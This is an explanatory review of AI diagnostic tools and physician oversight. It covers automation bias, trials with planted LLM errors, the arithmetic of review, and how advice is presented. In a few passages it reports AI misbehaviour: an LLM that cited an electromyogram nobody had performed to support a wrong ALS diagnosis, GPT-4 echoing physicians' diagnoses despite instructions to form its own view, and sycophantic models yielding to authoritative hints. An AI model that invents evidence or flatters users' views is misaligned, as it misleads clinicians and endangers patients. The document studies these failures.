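Doctorina led on diagnosis, with 82% of its first choices correct, compared with 57% for the physicians. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on tests and treatment, though its lead over Doctorina could be due to chance.

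The raters could see whether a plan came from a physician or an AI, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores. Nkansah and colleagues kept only one final rating for each plan, so they couldn't measure how often raters would disagree. Raters also judged the four general models separately and later, so the comparison between those models and Doctorina is rough. The researchers had two eligible runs of Doctorina and chose the one with fewer technical failures as the main result. Doctorina led the physicians in treatment by 23 points in that run and by 17 in the other.

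The company's interest in the result is a good reason to doubt the exact size of Doctorina's lead, but that interest doesn't easily explain why three of the four competing general models also scored well above the physicians. The conditions the physicians worked under might explain some of the gap, since physicians normally examine their patients and look things up.

The study also shows that an AI's diagnosis and its treatment plan can differ in quality. In 23 of Doctorina's cases, the first diagnosis was correct but the tests or treatment were rated below good. In 14, the first diagnosis was wrong but both were rated good or excellent, which is possible because different diseases can call for the same first steps. A physician who has confirmed the AI's diagnosis therefore still has to review the treatment.

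### Why a physician might have to answer for the plan

Parsons and Adam Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School, argue in an October commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that physicians must keep responsibility for treatment however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News summarizes the commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

Parsons and Rodman argue that no treatment is correct for everyone with a disease. Trials and guidelines describe the patients researchers studied, but a physician's own patients often have other illnesses, different circumstances or different goals. Good physicians therefore depart from the standard treatment quite often, and somebody has to be accountable when they do. Parsons and Rodman define accountability as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision.

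They also claim that accountability affects the quality of the decision, because a physician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose." This holds only if the physician still thinks the decision through and has a stake in how it turns out. By that standard, a physician who signs an AI's plan without reading it is not accountable in any useful sense, even if a court would hold them liable.

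### The case against physician control

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) expect that AI alone will soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five kinds of mental work, including choosing treatments that follow guidelines. If they are right, a physician with the final say will sometimes replace a better plan with a worse one, and holding the physician accountable won't help a patient who is harmed as a result.

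*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites two studies. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that adding a human to an AI that was already better than humans made the results worse. In a 2023 randomized trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Two of the article's four authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

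A hypothetical example shows why their argument becomes stronger as AI improves. Suppose an AI gives 80 of 1,000 patients a bad plan. A physician reviews every plan, corrects half of the bad ones and spoils 5% of the good ones. That fixes 40 plans and spoils 46, so 86 patients end up with a bad plan. If a better AI makes only 20 bad plans, the same physician fixes 10 and spoils 49, so 59 patients end up with a bad plan, almost three times as many as without review. Accountability improves these figures only if it makes the physician correct more bad plans or spoil fewer good ones.

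### Testing the two arguments

The studies of written cases give Emanuel and colleagues some support. In Google's study, the same grader placed 163 of the AI's 200 plans at the top level, compared with 140 of the physicians' revised plans, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying the AI. In the GPT-4 trial, having a physician involved made no clear difference to the score.

But both studies scored plans against a written standard, with no real patients to say what they wanted. If a physician withholds blood thinners from the woman with the ulcer and the answer key recommends them, the grader counts a sound decision as an error. Bergamaschi and colleagues accept that, for this reason, following a guideline is an imperfect measure of good care. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* adds that better scores on such measures don't necessarily mean better care, and cites a trial in Kenya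 in which AI advice improved written treatment plans but not the main patient outcome.

This weakens the case for using AI alone, but it doesn't prove that physicians should be involved. Parsons and Rodman's argument depends on physicians departing from the standard answer for good reasons more often than for bad ones, and none of these studies measured that. An AI could also ask the patient about her fear of bleeding. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) argues that Emanuel and colleagues undervalue what physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. He admits that nobody knows how much of medicine this covers or how long it will last.

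Another weakness in the claim that accountability improves decisions is that physicians and patients face different risks. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid lump harmless while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy for the patient, but a specialist who overrides it must document and justify the decision and may be liable if the AI was right. Fear of blame pushes the specialist toward the biopsy whether or not it is best for the patient. The regret model of Tsalatsanis and colleagues similarly predicts that physicians who dread missing a disease may treat it when its probability is too low to justify treatment.

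One party can also make a decision while another answers for it. A hospital or a company could accept responsibility for an AI that adjusts insulin, check its results and compensate patients it harms. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in October 2026 for dividing responsibility for clinical AI among different parties. The medical reference service epocrates notes that liability rules still assume a supervising human.

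The phrase "however accurate AI becomes" therefore seems too strong to apply to every treatment decision. Insulin dosing has an agreed goal, and blood sugar readings soon show whether the dose is right. If an AI reliably doses insulin better than physicians do, being accountable for the result is not enough reason for a physician to adjust each dose by hand. Parsons and Rodman's argument is stronger when the options carry different kinds of harm and the choice depends on the patient's wishes, as with the lump in the lung.

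In those cases, a physician who rejects the AI's plan should be able to justify the decision with a specific fact about the patient, not general distrust of the AI's advice or fear of blame. For example, if the patient had a bleeding ulcer last month, a colleague can check that in the record and the patient can discuss it.

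## How wrong AI suggestions change the final decision

Physicians can also accept advice they should have rejected. Suppose the 58-year-old woman with chest pain has a clot in her lung, and her physician suspects one before reading an AI list that puts pneumonia first. If the physician then settles on pneumonia, that is a harmful switch, a change from a right answer to a wrong one after AI advice. A helpful switch is the reverse. AI advice makes a physician more accurate only if it leads to more helpful switches than harmful ones.

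### Why physicians accept wrong suggestions

Several habits of thought can lead to a harmful switch, and most studies can't separate them. One is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information. Researchers can measure how far advice moves an estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight a physician gives to advice is 0 if the physician ignores the AI and 1 if the physician adopts its estimate. If a physician first thinks a clot is 10% likely, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 25%, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found average weights of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors who used an AI to assess cancer risk.

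In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate visible. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Averaging two independent estimates is sensible when they are about equally good, but it does harm when the AI's estimate is far off and the physician can't tell. Anchoring also seems to depend on when physicians see the AI's output. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw an LLM's explanation before forming their own view.

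According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians who accept a machine's guidance may also stop looking for further evidence, reportedly most often when the machine classifies a case as normal. If pneumonia seems to explain the woman's symptoms, her physician may never ask about the cancer she had some years ago.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to findings that support a diagnosis and to ignore findings that contradict it. A physician who already believes the patient has pneumonia may take a faint shadow on the chest X-ray for an infection, although a blood clot in the lung can also cause one.

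LLMs write fluently and in a confident tone, which may make their advice seem better founded than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Automation bias can occur without fluent text. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of machines that read heart tracings and print a short interpretation. When the machines wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases.

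A tool's good record can make its errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 20% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was wrong, compared with 80% when it was right. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% with correct ratings to 46% with wrong ones. Because the researchers invented the AI's ratings, these figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists, but they suggest that experience gives only partial protection.

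### Wrong entries and missing entries

Rosbach and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A commission error is accepting a wrong suggestion, such as treating the woman for pneumonia because the AI ranked it first. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as missing an aortic dissection because it wasn't on the AI's list. The physician can check a wrong diagnosis on the list against the patient's findings, but nothing on the list prompts them to consider a missing one.

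*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the effects of both incorrect and missing warnings from software that flags dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software gave no warning about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software. They may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe.

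In a small trial in Japan, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues gave 22 physicians 16 vignettes based on real patients (*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, 2021). The physicians had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. Half the physicians also saw a list of ten diagnoses for each case from an AI system that predates today's LLMs. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI's list included the correct diagnosis in only eight of the 16.

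| | Correct with the AI list | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| List included the correct diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List left it out | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence that incomplete lists do harm, but it does show that the physicians relied on the lists. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a further analysis of the same trial, 56% of the diagnoses that physicians wrote after seeing the eight incomplete lists were on those lists, about 15 percentage points more than among physicians who hadn't seen them.

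Most interns said they looked at the AI's list soon after reading the case, before thinking of diagnoses themselves, while most senior physicians said they thought of diagnoses first. In 25% of the interns' cases, every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the AI, compared with 9.4% for the most senior group, but only three interns saw the lists.

### Experiments with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial of wrong LLM advice in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional resources. The researchers planted serious errors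 in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians, and none in those given to the other half.

The main outcome in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) was a diagnostic reasoning score. Under the registered plan, physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each one, and proposing sensible next steps, as well as for their leading diagnosis. The physicians who marked the answers did not know which group each came from.

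| | No planted errors | Errors planted in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences reported in the preprint come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the plain differences between the averages. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either adjusted difference.

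The averages also cover all six vignettes, although only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in reasoning scores on the affected vignettes was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably never read the planted errors. The effect on those who did may have been even larger.

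Bihorac describes one of the cases, in which a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In support, it cited results from an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, but nobody had given the physicians any such results.

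A physician could have caught this error by looking for the electromyogram in the case or by asking how ALS would explain the antibodies. But the invented test made the AI's suggestion look better supported than the correct diagnosis, and a physician who assumed the test was somewhere in the file had little reason to doubt the AI.

The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions, but not whether the course helped, because everyone took it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested reliability ratings beside the advice as an extra safeguard.

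The study also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because the comparison group had AI advice without planted errors. The difference between the groups' scores includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of help from right advice. If the physicians given flawed advice would also have scored 73% without AI, the advice did them no harm overall. Errors in half of the recommendations may also have made these physicians more suspicious than they would be in a clinic where the AI is usually right.

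An earlier US study did include cases without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians vignettes of patients whose lungs were failing. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The models were conventional image models, not LLMs.

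Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. A biased prediction therefore lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. By this rough calculation, the tool would improve accuracy only if fewer than about one in five predictions were biased.

### Whether the AI's reasons help physicians spot errors

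Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from being misled by biased predictions. Half the clinicians saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from that model highlighting irrelevant areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who didn't have it. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps and 11.3 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

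LLMs can give reasons in words. An agentic system also uses tools, such as a literature search or a medical calculator, and the user can see what it looked up. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers collected in June 2025 from OpenAI's o3 with its tools on, o3 with its tools off, and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians reviewed 315 exam and textbook cases without knowing which system had produced each answer. They judged the reasoning of the two o3 versions and ranked the final answers of all three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them.

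The physicians preferred the agentic reasoning in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. However, the agentic answers contained the correct one in only 34.9% of cases, according to an LLM judge. Physicians ranked 49 (23.9%) of the wrong agentic answers first, which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance.

That label seems too strong. The physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong, so the top answer may only have been the least bad. Random ranking would have put about a third of the wrong answers first. The physicians also ranked nearly all of the correct agentic answers first, so they could tell right from wrong to some extent. About 32% of the agentic answers they ranked first were wrong, which is more worrying. The study recorded preferences, not decisions about patients, so it can't show how often a physician would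 have switched.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded whether physicians changed their answers after seeing an LLM's. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. After each answer, they saw the answer and citations of an LLM that searches medical texts. They judged whether the citations supported the LLM's answer and could then change their own.

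Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one 110 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. The citations seem to have influenced both kinds of switch. The table shows what physicians did when only the LLM was right and when only they were right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the LLM | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
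| Physician adopted the LLM's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Only 48 decisions carried that risk, so this estimate is imprecise. The physicians judged the citations, and some who already believed the LLM may have been more likely to think the citations supported it. Even so, a citation offers little protection against a wrong answer if the reader misjudges what it supports. A physician who opens a source should check whether it rules out the diagnosis they had in mind.

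### The arithmetic of review

Good review requires physicians to accept the AI's corrections and reject its errors, and a simple model shows how well they must do both. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 85%, and that their errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the physician gets wrong. There are four possibilities:

- Both are right in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of cases.
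- Only the AI is right in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%.
- Only the physician is right in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%.
- Both are wrong in 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%.

Let c be the share of the AI's corrections that the physician accepts, and e the share of its errors that the physician accepts in place of a right answer. If cases in which both are right stay right and cases in which both are wrong stay wrong, then

final accuracy = 70% + 25.5% × c − 10.5% × e

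A physician who accepts half of the AI suggestions that would correct an error and half of those that would introduce one raises their accuracy from 70% to 77.5% (70 + 12.75 − 5.25). This is still below the accuracy of the AI alone. The physician improves without distinguishing good advice from bad because the AI is right more often than the physician.

To beat both, the physician has to exceed the AI's 85%. This happens only if the errors they reject outnumber the corrections they reject:

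10.5% × (1 − e) > 25.5% × (1 − c)

The physician must therefore reject wrong advice at least 2.4 times as readily as right advice. A physician who rejects half of the AI's errors can reject only about a fifth of its corrections, and one who rejects every error must still accept at least 59% of the corrections.

Physicians and AI systems often fail on the same cases, because the illness is unusual or an important fact is missing from the record. The table keeps their individual accuracies at 70% and 85%, with both assumed to be wrong on the same 10% of cases.

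| | Independent errors | Errors that often coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 25.5% | 20% |
| Only the physician is right | 10.5% | 5% |
| Both are wrong | 4.5% | 10% |
| Accuracy if the physician accepts half of each | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy with perfect review | 95.5% | 90% |
| How much more readily the physician must reject wrong advice than right advice to beat the AI | 2.4 times | 4 times |

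When a physician and an AI tend to make errors in the same cases, the physician can catch fewer of the AI's errors. Even perfect review then achieves less, and it is harder for the physician to be more accurate than the AI. If the physician were wrong in every case that the AI got wrong, review could not improve on the AI's accuracy. Agreement between the two is also less reassuring when their errors overlap. If each one's own accuracy stays the same, the overlap does not affect the results of a physician who, when the two disagree, accepts half of the AI's correct suggestions and half of its wrong ones.

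The numbers from Chanda and colleagues fit this pattern. They imply that the LLM alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the physicians achieved with its help. The physicians were initially wrong along with the LLM in 44 decisions, whereas independent errors would have produced about 27. The physicians rejected 64.6% of the LLM's errors and 35.7% of its corrections. They were thus 1.8 times as likely to reject an error as a correction, but to beat the LLM they would have needed a ratio of about 3.6.

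When a doctor and an AI independently make the same mistake, it can look like automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice. An AI assistant proposed diagnoses in all 260 consultations, but the doctors could see them in only 140. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden.

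The difference between 57% and 40% was not statistically significant, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Even so, without the hidden suggestions, a reader might have blamed the AI for all 29 matches, although many of these doctors would probably have made the same mistake alone.

### What a clinic can track

A clinic can make the same counts if it records four things for each case: the physician's diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI's diagnosis, the physician's diagnosis afterward, and the diagnosis that later proves correct. The first has to be recorded before the AI's answer appears, or the clinic can't tell whether the physician switched. Recording it is useful even if doing so doesn't improve the decision, and it didn't in a heart-sound experiment that Bihorac mentions.

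| Measure | Calculation | Result in Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful switches | Changes from wrong to right, out of all decisions | 110 of 736 (14.9%) |
| Harmful switches | Changes from right to wrong, out of all decisions | 23 of 736 (3.1%) |
| Right advice accepted | Out of cases where only the AI was right at first | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Wrong advice overridden | Out of cases where only the physician was right at first | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

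The two acceptance measures should be considered together, because a physician who distrusts every suggestion will reject all the wrong advice but also the good advice that would have corrected the physician's own errors. Clinicians in Kenya have also rejected good advice.

Clinics should also state which denominator they use. The 23 harmful switches are 3.1% of all decisions, but 4.4% of the decisions in which the physician was right at first. The physician followed wrong advice in only 17 of them, and those 17 are 35% of the cases in which the LLM could have misled a physician who was right. In the other six, the physician dropped a right answer that the LLM shared. Rosbach and colleagues put automation bias at about 7% in their own experiment and cite 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Such figures don't mean that physicians resist more than 90% of wrong advice.

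A clinic will need many cases to measure the override rate well. If the physician's and the AI's errors are independent, at the accuracies assumed above, 1,000 cases would include only about 105 in which the physician could keep a right answer by overriding wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues had 48 such decisions, and their 95% confidence interval for the override rate ran from 51% to 78%.

The correct diagnosis may also remain unconfirmed, as it did for about half of the patients in the Boston clinic. If a physician changes the diagnosis from a clot to pneumonia and nobody orders a scan, the chart will list pneumonia, and the clinic may count a harmful change as a helpful one. Follow-up should therefore include patients who come back or go to another hospital and receive a different diagnosis.

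Counting switches also misses omission errors, because a physician who never thought of aortic dissection didn't switch away from it. The clinic can look for these separately by checking how often the AI's list omitted the final diagnosis and whether the physician had added it.

Switches differ in importance. In the earlier example, treating a clot had a benefit of 18 and treating pneumonia had a benefit of 3. With those values, one harmful switch that leaves a clot untreated cancels out six helpful switches that lead to treatment for pneumonia. A clinic should therefore review each harmful switch as well as count how many there are.

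## Arranging the review so that errors are caught

If a clinic finds too many harmful switches, it can change whether the physician or the AI gives an opinion first, how the AI presents its reasons, what warnings appear beside them, and whether the physician reviews the case during the visit or later. Researchers have run randomized experiments on each of these choices, though mostly with written cases or actors rather than real patients.

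### Who gives an opinion first

A physician who reads the AI's list first may anchor on it, and an AI that receives the physician's diagnosis first may just agree with it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, more than half of them still in training. The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes and worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyze each case, list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticize both its own diagnoses and the physician's.

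In one group, physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving any answer. In the other, they first wrote their own answers, pasted them into the chat with the case, and could then revise them. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each entry, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Who worked on the case | Average score |
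|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favor of the AI going first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

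This result probably depends on the AI being good at these particular cases. It scored 12 points higher than physicians without it, so a physician who relied on it would usually improve. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial can't show which order protects better against wrong advice. Columbia University found that physicians defer more to an explanation they see first, which suggests that putting the AI first is riskier when the AI is wrong.

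A clinic could also show the AI's suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient. The Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues compared doctors who saw live suggestions with doctors who saw none. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in about 75% of consultations with suggestions and 62% without. No group saw the suggestions only afterward, so the study doesn't show whether live advice is better than later advice.

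#### Why an agreeing AI proves little

Everett and colleagues also compared the AI's list with the physician's in 58 randomly chosen cases, half from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases (about 14 of 29) when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% (1 of 29) when it hadn't. This happened even though the AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answers while forming its own view. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, and the sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

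Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a physician's diagnosis is right 70% of the time. An AI that hasn't seen the diagnosis lists it in 85% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. A second AI sees the diagnosis before making its list, and includes it in half of the cases where it would otherwise have left it out.

| | AI that hasn't seen the diagnosis | AI that has seen it |
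|---|---|---|
| Lists the diagnosis when it is right | 85% | 92.5% |
| Lists the diagnosis when it is wrong | 30% | 65% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Probability that the diagnosis is right once the AI agrees | 87% | 77% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses the AI leaves off its list | 70% | 35% |

Agreement from the first AI raises the physician's probability of being right from 70% to 87%, while agreement from the second raises it only to 77%. The last row matters more for safety, because physicians have reason to look again when the AI's list omits their diagnosis, and the second AI's list omits only half as many of their wrong diagnoses as the first's.

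Models also seem to be poor at challenging a diagnosis they are given. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026) summarizes a preprint by Hassoon and colleagues that tested whether 16 models would challenge an incorrect diagnosis. The best models caught about half of the errors, and medically irrelevant details easily influenced the results. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found that misleading hints made models less accurate, especially when the hint seemed to come from an authority. A physician who mentions suspecting pneumonia is giving this kind of hint. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that argues more generally that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of canceling out.

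Bihorac proposes giving the physician and the AI the same case and having each record an impression before either sees the other's. Neither group in the trial worked this way, so its benefit is unproven. But it avoids both kinds of anchoring, and the physician only has to write down the diagnosis and leave it out of the prompt.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Requiring clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's is called cognitive forcing. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode recommends this in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asks developers to build it into their software. The idea is plausible because a physician who has already written down "pulmonary embolism" should want a reason before changing it.

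It did not work in a recent test. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half saw the AI's verdict before answering, while the other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but they had edited its verdicts so that it got steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

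Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's verdict stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the recordings weren't getting harder. On the last ten, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so rejecting its verdict meant answering correctly. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who recorded their own judgment first rejected the AI's verdict less often (52% of the time) than those who saw the verdict first (65%).

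Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may be the reason.

The result applies only partly to differential diagnosis. A physician who disagrees with an AI list can ask another question, examine the patient or look for the finding that the AI cites, whereas someone who is unsure about a recorded heart sound can do little except play it again. Writing down a differential diagnosis, unlike giving a yes-or-no answer, also makes the AI's omissions easy to see, such as when the physician wrote "aortic dissection" and it isn't on the AI's list. The participants were also less experienced than most reviewers (38% were final-year medical students), and real systems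 seldom go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

However, the heart-sound AI gave no reasons for its verdicts, while an LLM can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. The participants also had no other patients waiting. Recording a judgment first may still help with differential diagnosis, but it shouldn't be a clinic's only safeguard.

Another approach is to have physicians judge how far to trust the AI in each case. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university. The ten who made this judgment gave the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of their answers, and the ten who didn't in 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the first group, physicians were right 54.5% of the time when they judged the AI correctly and 20.8% when they misjudged it, though this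 may only mean that both tasks are easier in some cases. They misjudged the AI in more than a third of cases, so asking for the judgment was not enough to make it reliable.

### How the AI presents its reasons

The format of an explanation seems to matter more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's answers in one of three formats.

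| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's accuracy in this format | Gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with a short reason for each | 65% for the first entry | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

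The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses with sound and with faulty explanations. The ranked list, the usual format for an AI differential, was the least helpful of the three, and radiologists followed its first entry in most cases where that entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and so discourage readers from thinking of others. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189.

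Some of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was not significant when they compared only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The figures for following wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format. Newer models may also make fewer or different mistakes.

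A model's written steps give the physician something to check, even though they may not match how the model reached its answer. If an AI puts pneumonia first for the 58-year-old woman with chest pain, the ranking alone is hard to dispute, but the physician can easily compare a step that mentions her fever with her chart. The physician still needs a list of diagnoses to look for dangerous omissions, so asking for both the list and the steps seems sensible, although the experiment did not test the combination.

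### Warnings beside the advice

A clinic can also flag doubtful advice. The researchers who had planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations in a trial in Pakistan ran a second, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes, and the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw two nudges, small cues meant to influence a decision without restricting it.

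The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85%, and the light would be red.

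Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered the score by 14 points, so the cues may prevent roughly half of that loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and the interval is wide. The trial of the cues can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

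It is less clear whether the light would turn red for an LLM's own mistakes. The researchers planted these errors, and other models may recognize a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. GPT-5.1 was also one of the three raters, so in ordinary use it would be rating its own advice. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, models that received a misleading hint from an authority were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A green light on a wrong answer could do harm, as missing warnings from prescribing software did.

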